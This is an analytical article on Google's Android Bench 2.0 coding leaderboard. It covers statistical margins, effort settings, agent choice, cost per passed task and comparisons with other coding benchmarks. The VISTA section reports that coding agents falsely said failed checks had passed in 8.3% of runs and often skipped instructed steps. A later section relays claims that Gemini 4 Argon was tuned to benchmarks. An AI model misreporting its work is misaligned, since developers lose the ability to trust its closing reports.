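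Running the same tasks more times would be easier than adding tasks but would help much less. Even with unlimited runs of each task, the margin of error on Sonnet 5.5's lead over Argon would fall only from 12.4 points to about 10.5. Sixty tasks with five runs each would reduce it to about 8.6.

Extra runs help answer the narrower question of which model does better on this set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks takes about nine runs per task, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. For an eight-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon on Google's thirty tasks, about six runs each would be enough, one more than Google already makes.

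Google could also get more information from the same number of runs by giving each model 150 different tasks and one attempt at each. The margin for GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon would then fall from 12.2 points to about 7.6. But Google would learn less about how consistently a model solves a given task, and its engineers would have to write and review 120 more tasks. New tasks from new apps would add more information than new tasks from Food Vibes or Signal.

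## What effort, coding agent and cost contribute

The margins of error reflect chance, but not differences in how Google ran the models. Each score measures a model together with its agent and effort setting. Google ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code at max effort and Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity SDK at high effort, so the gap between their scores could come partly from the agents or effort settings.

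### Effort at the top of the table

The top three models, Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, ran at max effort. The next three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Argon, ran at high. A higher setting usually takes longer and costs more because the model writes more text, which its maker charges for.

The split doesn't prove that effort decided the order, because the three leaders are also newer than Astra and Fable 5.1, whose results date from September. Max effort alone isn't enough for a high score. Kimi K3 also ran at max and passed only 12.0% of its runs, and in November Meta's Muse Wonder passed 13.3% at the same setting.

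Sonnet 5.5 ranked first at max effort, the only setting for which Google has published its result. It took almost five times as long over the thirty tasks as the older Claude Sonnet 5 and cost more than five times as much. Some of its improvement over Sonnet 5, which passed 6.7% of its runs, may have come from that extra work. Argon had no setting above high when Google unveiled it.

### Two results for Opus 5.5

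The nearest thing to a controlled test of effort is a pair of results for Opus 5.5, which Google ran twice in the same agent on the same thirty tasks. Both are in Google's archive:

| | 6 October table | 26 October table |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | not stated | max |
| Runs passed, out of 150 | 49 | 56 |
| Pass rate | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Completion rate | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Time for thirty tasks | 15.2 hours | 56.6 hours |
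| Cost of thirty tasks | $215 | $1,150 |
| Cost per passed task | $22 | $103 |

Opus 5.5's earlier result has no effort label. High is a reasonable guess, because Google later gave that label to Fable 5.1's unchanged result from the same table, but it labelled other results from that table "default" or "max". Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to have run at max both times, given the increases in time and cost. Google also doesn't say whether it used the same version of Claude Code both times.

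If effort was the only difference, max effort led to seven more successful runs out of 150, a gain of 4.7 points. The margin of error for the same tasks is about 5.9 points, so chance could account for the whole gain. Each round of the full task set cost $935 more at max effort and produced an average of 1.4 more finished tasks, or about $670 for each extra task.

The small total hides large changes on individual tasks. Opus 5.5 gained 19 passes on six tasks and lost 12 on six others:

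| Task | Passes on 6 October | Passes on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Food Vibes: All Filters screen | 0 | 5 |
| Signal: profile-editing screens to Compose | 0 | 5 |
| Now in Android: picture-in-picture | 1 | 5 |
| Food Vibes: user account | 3 | 5 |
| Now in Android: Kotlin Multiplatform | 3 | 5 |
| Signal: Java to Kotlin | 4 | 5 |
| BlueWallet: React Native to native Android | 3 | 2 |
| Pocket Casts: Retrofit to Ktor | 5 | 4 |
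| Droidcon: accessibility support | 3 | 1 |
| Now in Android: camera | 5 | 3 |
| Food Vibes: bottom navigation and search | 3 | 1 |
| Bitwarden: Hilt to Koin | 4 | 0 |

The first two rows are hard to explain by luck. If the model's chance of passing a task had stayed the same, a switch between no passes and five would happen in at most about one task in 126, but it happened in two of the thirty. Max effort probably helped on those two. The fall from four passes to none on Bitwarden is weaker evidence that max effort hurt, since one change of that size among thirty tasks isn't surprising.

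A developer could spend the same money on more attempts instead. Five attempts at each task at the earlier setting cost about $1,077, slightly less than one attempt at each task at max. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 14 of the 30 tasks, while a single attempt at max succeeded on 11.2 on average. But the developer has to recognize which attempt worked, and many of the failed apps look finished.

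Extra effort by its rivals may have widened Argon's distance from the top, but Argon was behind Opus 5.5 even without it. In the earlier table of 6 October, Opus 5.5 cost a fifth less than Argon later did and took less than a third of the time, yet it passed 49 runs to Argon's 32. That is a lead of 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 9.3 points for similar new tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol also beat Argon with less time and money, but chance could explain that gap.

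The case that lower effort held a model back is stronger for Astra and Fable 5.1. If max effort gave each of them the same seven extra passes, Astra would have 49 and move ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol into third place, while Fable 5.1 would have 41 and stay fifth. Their gains may differ, but Sol leads Astra by only two passes, so a gain of three would put Astra ahead.

### The change of agent in July

No model in the version 2.0 tables has run in two different coding agents, so the best evidence on agents comes from version 1.0. Until June, Google ran every model in that version in mini-swe-agent v1, a simple general-purpose agent for benchmarks. After moving to Harbor and a newer agent in July, Google announced that re-running all the models had caused a "minor shift in scoring".

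Seventeen models appear in both the June and the July tables. One of them, Google's small Gemma 4 26B, has exactly the same score, time and cost in both, so Google probably carried its old result over. Of the other sixteen, fifteen scored higher in July, one scored the same and none scored lower. The median rise was about five points. These are nine of the sixteen:

| Model | June score (%) | July score (%) | Change | June cost | July cost |
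|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 80.2 | +6.2 | $134 | $138 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 74.1 | +1.7 | $92 | $83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.4 | 73.7 | +1.3 | $48 | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0.0 | $124 | $97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.7 | 71.1 | +7.4 | $147 | $166 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6 | 67.6 | +9.0 | $43 | $49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4 | 67.0 | +8.6 | $40 | $128 |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 52.0 | 60.8 | +8.8 | $75 | $9 |
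| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.0 | 62.5 | +20.5 | $34 | $30 |

"Minor" is a fair word for GPT-5.4 but an odd one for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which gained more than twenty points. 9to5Google's *Google is changing how it judges AI models for Android coding* used stronger language, saying most models had new scores because "the underlying rules have essentially changed".

Scores rose by different amounts for different models, which changed the ranking. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from 1.6 points to 6.1. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from five points behind Opus 4.7 in June to 2.4 points ahead in July. That 7.4-point swing is nearly as large as the eight-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon in October.

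The agent isn't necessarily responsible for all of this, because Google changed several things at once. Harbor also sets up the containers and, according to Android Developers, requires models to request commands through structured calls instead of blocks of ordinary text. A model that often got the text format wrong could gain a lot from this without getting better at Android work, which may be what happened with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The companies could also have updated their models or changed their prices in the meantime. The tables don't list effort settings for either month, so those may have changed too.

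Working longer does not explain all the gains either. Sonnet 4.6 took twice as long in July and cost three times as much, so longer work could explain its gain. But MiMo 2.5 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gained almost nine points while its time fell by more than half and its cost by seven-eighths. GPT-5.4 also did slightly better, although its time fell from 21.2 hours to 8.4.

The July figures come from much shorter tasks, so they can't be used to correct the October scores. But they show that changing the test set-up can change the gap between two models by several points. On tasks that take hundreds of steps, the coding agent has more chances to help or hurt the result, though nobody has measured the size of this effect on Android Bench 2.0.

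### The price of a passed task

Google's cost figure is the average for one attempt at all thirty tasks. Dividing it by the average number of tasks passed gives the cost of each success, including the money spent on failures:

| Model | Cost of thirty tasks | Tasks passed on average | Cost per passed task | Time for thirty tasks | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1,575 | 12.0 | $131 | 70.7 hours | 2 h 21 min |
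| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,150 | 11.2 | $103 | 56.6 hours | 1 h 53 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $100 | 8.8 | $11 | 26.6 hours | 53 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | $376 | 8.4 | $45 | 7.9 hours | 16 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $493 | 6.8 | $72 | 22.2 hours | 44 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $268 | 6.4 | $42 | 52.8 hours | 1 h 46 min |

The winner has the highest cost per passed task of the six, nearly twelve times that of GPT-6.1 Sol. At max effort, Sonnet 5.5 was slower and more expensive than Opus 5.5, although it is meant to be the faster and cheaper of the two. Astra was by far the fastest. Its attempts took 16 minutes, short enough for a developer to wait at the desk, compared with two hours and twenty minutes for Sonnet 5.5.

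Argon had the second-lowest cost per passed task of the six, but it also took the most time per passed task, at over eight hours. Astra needed under one hour.

GPT-6.1 Sol's cost deserves some caution. In September, GPT-5.6 Terra cost less than a quarter as much to run as GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, with both successors at max effort, GPT-6.1 Terra cost $178 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $100, even though Terra finished sooner. Sol may have used far fewer tokens (the short pieces of text by which companies charge), or OpenAI may have priced them differently. Google's version 2.0 tables leave out token counts, so readers can't check.

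None of these figures includes the developer's own time. Suppose a developer repeats a task until an attempt passes and spends c dollars' worth of time checking each attempt. The average cost of a success is then:

**(cost per attempt + c) / pass rate**

An attempt cost about $52.50 with Sonnet 5.5, which had a pass rate of 40.0%, and $3.32 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a pass rate of 29.3%. Sol is therefore cheaper per passed task unless checking each attempt costs more than about $132. This calculation treats all tasks as equally likely to pass, but they aren't, and repeating an attempt wastes money on tasks that the model always fails.

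Each success cost even less at the bottom of the table. GPT-6 Luna's thirty tasks cost $5.30, or about $1.70 for each one it passed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which Google added in November, cost $9.90 and passed 26 of 150 runs. Argon passed only six more runs and cost 27 times as much. But DeepSeek's completion rate was more than ten points lower than Argon's, so its failures probably leave the developer with more to repair.

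### Google's warnings about cost and time

Android Developers warns that a model that fails early looks cheap and fast because it stops using money and time. It advises comparing cost and time only between models with similar pass and completion rates. Luna completed only 53.2% of the work on average, so some of its low cost may come from stopping or failing early. The six leading models had similar completion rates, so their costs are easier to compare.

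Dividing cost by passes only partly solves the problem. No model passed eleven of the thirty tasks in October, but each model's total cost includes its attempts at them. A model that worked on them for hours therefore looks worse than one that stopped after ten minutes, although neither passed. Google doesn't publish costs for individual tasks, so the cost of these attempts can't be subtracted.

Prices are another difficulty, because Google uses whatever price a company charged on the day of the test, and carried-over results keep their old costs. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens sent to Opus 5.5 and $20 per million that it writes, 20% less than for Opus 5. The price of cache reads fell further, from 50 cents to 20 cents. A coding agent resends the history of its work to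 the model at each step, and a cache lets the company store the repeated part and charge less for it. In a run with hundreds of steps, that discount can matter more than the main price.

Anthropic expected typical jobs to cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to Franzen, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens. On Android Bench the cost fell further, from $861 for Opus 5 in September to $215 for Opus 5.5 in the 6 October table. Google gave no effort setting for either result, so the comparison isn't a clean test of Anthropic's estimate. At max effort, however, Opus 5.5 cost a third more than Opus 5 had.

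A low price per token is therefore a poor guide to the total cost. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash lands on Google’s Android coding rankings* gives an earlier example, from June, when Google still published token counts. A full run of the test cost $147 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $48 with the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, although Google had presented Flash as the cheaper and faster alternative. Flash's tokens cost over a third less on average, but it used almost five times as many. It also scored almost nine points lower.

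Android Developers says its token counts may not reflect savings from caching unless a company reports them, so a developer's actual bill could be lower than the listed cost. If only some companies report these savings, the cost comparison is unfair.

The times include the delay in sending data between Google's computers and each company's servers, which depends on distance and routing, so they don't measure the model's speed alone. This delay might explain a small difference, but it can hardly explain why Sonnet 5.5 took nine times as long as Astra.

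### What a fair test would hold constant

To compare models alone, Google would have to run them all in the same agent, as it did in version 1.0. But the July results show that the old agent suited some models much better than others, so sharing it did not give them an equal chance. A company may also train its model to use the tools in its own agent, and a common agent would then hide some of what the model can do.

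That is a good argument for Google's present method. A developer who subscribes to Claude will often use it in Claude Code, and wants to know how well the two work together. Android Developers also gives a broader reason for adding the companies' own agents, saying that this "shows how harness design impacts developer outcomes" ("harness" is another name for the coding agent). The table can't show that yet, because no model in it has run in two agents.

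Developers can also combine models and agents in other ways. Google says Android Studio, the main program for writing Android apps, accepts any AI model and now supports a choice of agents. Argon's 21.3% may not apply when it is used in a different agent. Antigravity SDK, for example, may have caused the Gemini models' shared failure on Signal's Java-to-Kotlin migration.

The best design would test each model twice, once in its maker's agent and once in a shared one such as OpenCode, which Google already uses for DeepSeek. Argon's poor result would probably be due to the agent if it did much better in OpenCode, and to the model if it did equally badly in both.

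Effort is harder to equalize because one company's "high" setting may involve far more work than another's, so running every model at "high" wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison. Google could instead give every model the same limit per task, such as $10 or one hour. It could also run each model at two or three settings and publish the pass rate and cost of each, so developers could choose the level they were willing to pay for. Either way, Google should collect all the results within the same few weeks, record the agent versions and calculate costs at fixed prices.

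Rerunning the six leading models in a common agent would not be expensive for a company of Google's size. Their five attempts at all thirty tasks cost about $20,000 at the October rates, and a rerun might cost roughly the same. A smaller step would be to run Astra and Fable 5.1 at max effort. Google could also add the missing effort label to Opus 5.5's earlier result at no cost. Only Google can do any of this, because the tasks are private.

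## How the same models do in other tests and in use

Only Google can rerun Android Bench, but other tests can show whether the same models rank in the same order. The comparison is imperfect because most mobile development tests cover older models, and the general coding tests that include the October models contain little or no Android work.

### Other tests of writing mobile apps

Some well-known Android tests have models use apps rather than write code. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models operate 94 existing apps by looking at the screen and tapping, for example to order a car. AndroidWorld works in much the same way. A good score on these tests is no evidence that a model can write an app.

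Tests of app writing predate Android Bench. *AppForge* (2025) had models build complete Android apps, and Android experts checked the specifications and tests.

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that resembles Google's Food Vibes tasks. Coding agents were given designs for ten web apps and eight Android apps and had to build each one from scratch, including its server and database. The eight Android apps average 72 screens each, and one is a food-delivery service. Every agent built every app three times.

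The researchers marked the buttons, text fields and other controls in the designs and noted what each should do. Their program runs the finished Android app on a simulated phone, looks for each control and gives it two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it matches the design and one for whether it works. It multiplies the two scores, so a button that matches the design but does nothing gets zero. The app's score is the average over all the controls, and an app that doesn't start gets zero. Because unfinished apps earn partial credit, this score is more like Google's completion rate than its pass rate.

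GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had the highest Android score of fourteen models, 0.378. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both in Claude Code, followed with 0.282 and 0.270. Astra is the only one of the six leading October models in VISTA. But Google's September table has three older OpenAI models in common with it, which makes four for comparison:

| Model | Android Bench, 17 September (pass rate, %) | VISTA, Android apps | VISTA, web apps |
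|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0 | 0.378 | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.3 | 0.228 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7 | 0.072 | 0.384 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.3 | 0.028 | 0.387 |

The models are in the same order in both Android columns, with Terra and Luna far behind, even though the two tests use different tasks and scoring. In the web column, Sol beats Astra, and Luna gets 84% of Astra's score. Web results from the same researchers would therefore have predicted the Android order poorly, which is a good argument for testing Android separately.

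This comparison covers only four models, though. Terra and Luna may have failed because of the size of the job rather than the platform, since VISTA's Android apps have almost six times as many screens as its web apps. The Android scores are also less certain than the web scores, because the researchers compared their placement scores with people's ratings only for web pages.

Records of these runs show that the agent never opened the design images in 44.5% of them, despite instructions to do so. In 8.3%, the agent reported that a check had passed when it had failed, so a developer who hands over a whole app can't rely on the agent's closing message.

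### Apps that build but don't work

Huawei's phones use a different operating system from Android, with its own programming language, ArkTS. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), by Huawei and research groups at Beihang and Fudan universities, has 153 tasks in apps for that system. The tasks are 71 bugs to fix, 32 features to add from a short request, and 50 to add from a detailed specification. As in Android Bench, the graders build the app, run it and operate it, and a task counts only if every check passes.

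Eight models running in Huawei's agent DevEco Code produced an app that built in 95 to 100% of cases, but they completed only 48 to 58% of the tasks. Similarly, most of the failed runs by the leading October models on Android Bench produced an app that built but then failed a test.

The tasks with detailed specifications were the hardest, and no model completed more than 35% of them. One requires four changes to the message box of a chat app, and an agent that misses any of them fails. A plus sign must open a tray of options, the box must grow with long text, a working Send button must appear when there is text, and the plus sign must return when the text is gone. These tasks also needed larger changes, with a median of about 490 lines, compared with fewer than 90 for the other two kinds.

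The best model, GLM-5.2, averaged 58.4% over three full rounds. Even with 153 tasks and nothing changed between rounds, its score ranged from 56.2% to 60.8%. The results date from August, too early to include Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon, so they can't be used to check Google's order. But anyone can download the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which is no longer possible with Android Bench.

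Two tests from early 2026 produced much lower scores. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) contains 407 bug fixes and improvements from 19 mobile apps, 13 of them native Android apps, and grades the models' versions by running tests. None of the four models tested solved more than 5.69%, even when given the files that needed changing. One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 16.1% on version 1.0 of Android Bench in the same month.

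The tasks were larger than those in version 1.0, with a median of 93 changed lines instead of 32. The researchers used Agentless, a fixed procedure for finding the relevant files and writing a change, which may also have held the models back because they couldn't choose their next step. Such low scores are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do in Claude Code or Codex.

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 features from the iPhone app of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The best of 22 combinations of model and agent passed 12%. The tests check only the text of the code change and never build the app, so a pass shows that the expected kinds of edits are present but can't show that the feature works. Over half of the failures came from missing feature flags, the switches a company uses to turn a new feature on or off, so the score partly measures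 whether a model follows one company's practices.

The success rate fell from 18% on tasks that needed changes in one or two files to 2% on those that needed changes in seven or more. Most of Google's tasks involve far more than seven files, but the leading models passed between 21% and 40% of their runs. Much of the difference is probably due to newer models and to migrations that repeat one simple change in many files.

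### Long projects in *Multi-step SWE*

Other mobile tests cover too few of the same models to check most of the October ranking. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers more of them, but it tests general software engineering. Of its 69 tasks, 38 are in C or C++, six are in Java, and none are in Kotlin, the main language of Android Bench.

Each task is a series of 5 to 15 steps, and the agent must build on the code it wrote earlier, so a bad decision in an early step can cause trouble in a later one. The agent gets two to four hours per step and typically 16 hours for a whole task, far longer than even the slowest leading model's average attempt on Android Bench.

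Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in 17.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon tied at 10.1%, and Astra succeeded in 6.9%. Opus 5.5 was also ahead of Sol, Argon and Astra on Android Bench, but Fable 5.1 and Argon were both behind Sol and Astra there.

The breakdown by kind of task explains Fable 5.1's high place. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out optimization, which usually means making a program run faster:

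| Model | Optimization (18 tasks) | New features (18) | Version upgrades (20) | Migrations (13) | All tasks | Without optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.8% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

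Fable 5.1 owes its place to optimization tasks, which Android Bench doesn't include. On the other 51 tasks, the order is Opus 5.5, Sol, and then Fable 5.1 and Astra almost level. Google's order is Opus 5.5, Sol, Astra, Fable 5.1. The two tests therefore agree much better than their headline scores suggest, although dropping a category after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find.

Migrations make up almost half of Android Bench, but the four models did about equally well on them here, each solving between 17.3% and 19.2% of its attempts.

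Chance affects the scores in this test too. The published ranges are 11.6 to 25.7% for Opus 5.5 and 2.9 to 12.0% for Astra. If these are 95% ranges and the errors are independent, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 11.6 ± 8.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 also led Astra on Android Bench, but by less than the margin of error for similar new tasks, so this test adds evidence that Opus 5.5 is ahead. On the same assumptions, its lead over Sol is 8.4 ± 8.9 points, a range that just includes zero. Its lead over Argon is the same size and about as uncertain. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow these margins.

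Argon finished about three points ahead of Astra, the reverse of their order on Android Bench. Neither gap is large enough to exclude chance.

Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps. If each step independently had that chance of success, the model would solve a typical eight-step task only about 1% of the time. It solved 18.5% of tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks. As on Android Bench, extra attempts therefore help less than one might hope. With four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% at least once.

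### The same agent for Argon and Sonnet 5.5

*Zero2Repo* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison than Android Bench does, because it has results for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Astra and Argon in the same agent, OpenCode. The models had to build whole software projects from scratch, and the researchers graded the projects with tests the models couldn't see.

On the 17 tasks with published results, Opus 5.5 passed every hidden test on 14, Astra on 12, and Sonnet 5.5 and Argon on nine each. However, two of Argon's results are given as a symbol instead of a percentage. On the other 15 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 and Argon each had nine perfect results and passed just over 99% of the hidden tests on average.

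The winner of Android Bench and the model in sixth place were therefore level on this test. But the test is too easy to show whether Google's agent, Antigravity SDK, caused Argon's poor result on Android Bench. All four models passed at least 92% of the hidden tests on every task that has a percentage score. Two models that differ on hard Android work could easily look equal on projects that both can almost finish.

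Sonnet 5.5's ranking below Opus 5.5 is also uncertain. Opus 5.5 had a perfect result on six tasks where Sonnet 5.5 didn't, and the reverse was true on one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

The choice of agent had no consistent effect. Astra had 15 perfect results in Codex, its maker's agent, and 12 in OpenCode. Opus 5.5 had 11 in Claude Code and 14 in OpenCode, while Sonnet 5.5 had ten in Claude Code and nine in OpenCode. Tian and colleagues had found a much larger effect with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which passed six of their 50 iPhone tasks in the commercial agent Cursor and one in OpenCode. They conclude that the agent matters as much as the model. A difference of five tasks is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the Opus 5.5 results show that OpenCode doesn't always lower a model's score.

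### Where the orders agree

The companies' own figures from September add three more tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1 and FrontierSWE v2. This table puts them beside the two academic tests, leaving out models other than these five:

| Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Android Bench | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra, Argon |
| Multi-step SWE | Opus 5.5, then GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon tied, then Astra |
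| Zero2Repo, in OpenCode | Opus 5.5, Astra, then Sonnet 5.5 and Argon about level |
| Zero2Repo, in the makers' agents | Astra, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Astra, Argon |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Argon, then Opus 5.5 and Astra about level |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Astra, Argon |

Opus 5.5 has the most consistent results. It beat Argon on every test that includes both models except DeepSWE, and it came first or second each time. Other tests give less support to Sonnet 5.5's first place. It also came first on Terminal-Bench, but its figure and Opus 5.5's come from different companies, which may have used different settings. On Zero2Repo, Sonnet 5.5 ranks behind Opus 5.5 in both kinds of agent.

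Effort may also differ from test to test, so some of these disagreements could come from the settings rather than the models.

Argon trailed Astra on four of the tests and beat it on two, DeepSWE and Multi-step SWE. The DeepSWE scores are Google's own, but Multi-step SWE comes from outside Google, so Argon's good results aren't limited to tests that Google reported. Argon's result on Android Bench was one of its worst.

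### What Google's employees said about Argon

There is much less evidence from people using these models than from tests. DoNews mentioned in its article on the October table that insiders had found that Argon had difficulty with some coding tasks. The claim comes from a Bloomberg report of 30 September, the day Google unveiled the model. Schoon (2026) covered the Bloomberg report the next day in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*.

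鲍 gives a longer account in Chinese in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*. People familiar with Argon told Bloomberg that it did well on standard tests but less well when employees used it for real work, especially coding. One mentioned front-end design, the programming of how an app or website looks and responds. Two thought the model suffered from "benchmaxxing", the industry's word for chasing test scores at the expense of usefulness.

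Google's announcement on the same day had presented Argon as a model for "real-world coding". Google told Bloomberg that the claims of poor performance were inaccurate and cited Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said a week earlier that Google was without question at the frontier. Another Chinese account, 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026), adds that Google's employees disagreed. Some thought Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini. Others thought the upcoming version had caught up, and an employee who knew the model's development denied that it did badly on messy, real programming work.

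The critics spoke almost four weeks before Google published the Android Bench table, so the table can't have influenced them. They also used the model for their own work, which no test fully imitates. But they were anonymous, nobody knows how many employees shared their view, and some may have used an earlier version. Google had an obvious interest in denying the story on launch day, and its general remark about being at the frontier didn't address the specific complaint about coding.

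Android Bench supports the general complaint better than the one about front-end design. On the Food Vibes tasks, which consist mostly of building screens from designs, Argon did about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1. On the other tasks it had the fewest passes of the six leading models. If Argon were particularly weak at front-end design, one would expect the opposite pattern. However, the Food Vibes tests check whether a screen matches a given design, and the employee may have meant that Argon makes poor design choices when it has no design to follow.

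The scores are only weak evidence of benchmaxxing, because a model that is better at some tasks than others would produce the same results. A model tuned to well-known tests should do worse on new or private ones. Argon fits that pattern in leading on DeepSWE but coming sixth on Android Bench, whose tasks are private. But it also trailed its rivals on Terminal-Bench, which is well known, and tied with Sol on Multi-step SWE, which came out after both models.

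### Which models developers choose

In July, 凤凰网 summarized a report by the news site Axios that no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. That would fit Google's weak results on Android Bench in September.

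The OpenRouter ranking predates Argon and covers every kind of use, from chatbots to translation. It also leaves out developers who work directly in Claude Code, Codex or Google's own tools, and they are probably a large share of those writing Android apps. Popularity depends on price and habit as well as quality. GPT-6.1 Sol could become the most used model among Android developers because an attempt costs about $3, even if they all agreed that Sonnet 5.5 writes better apps.
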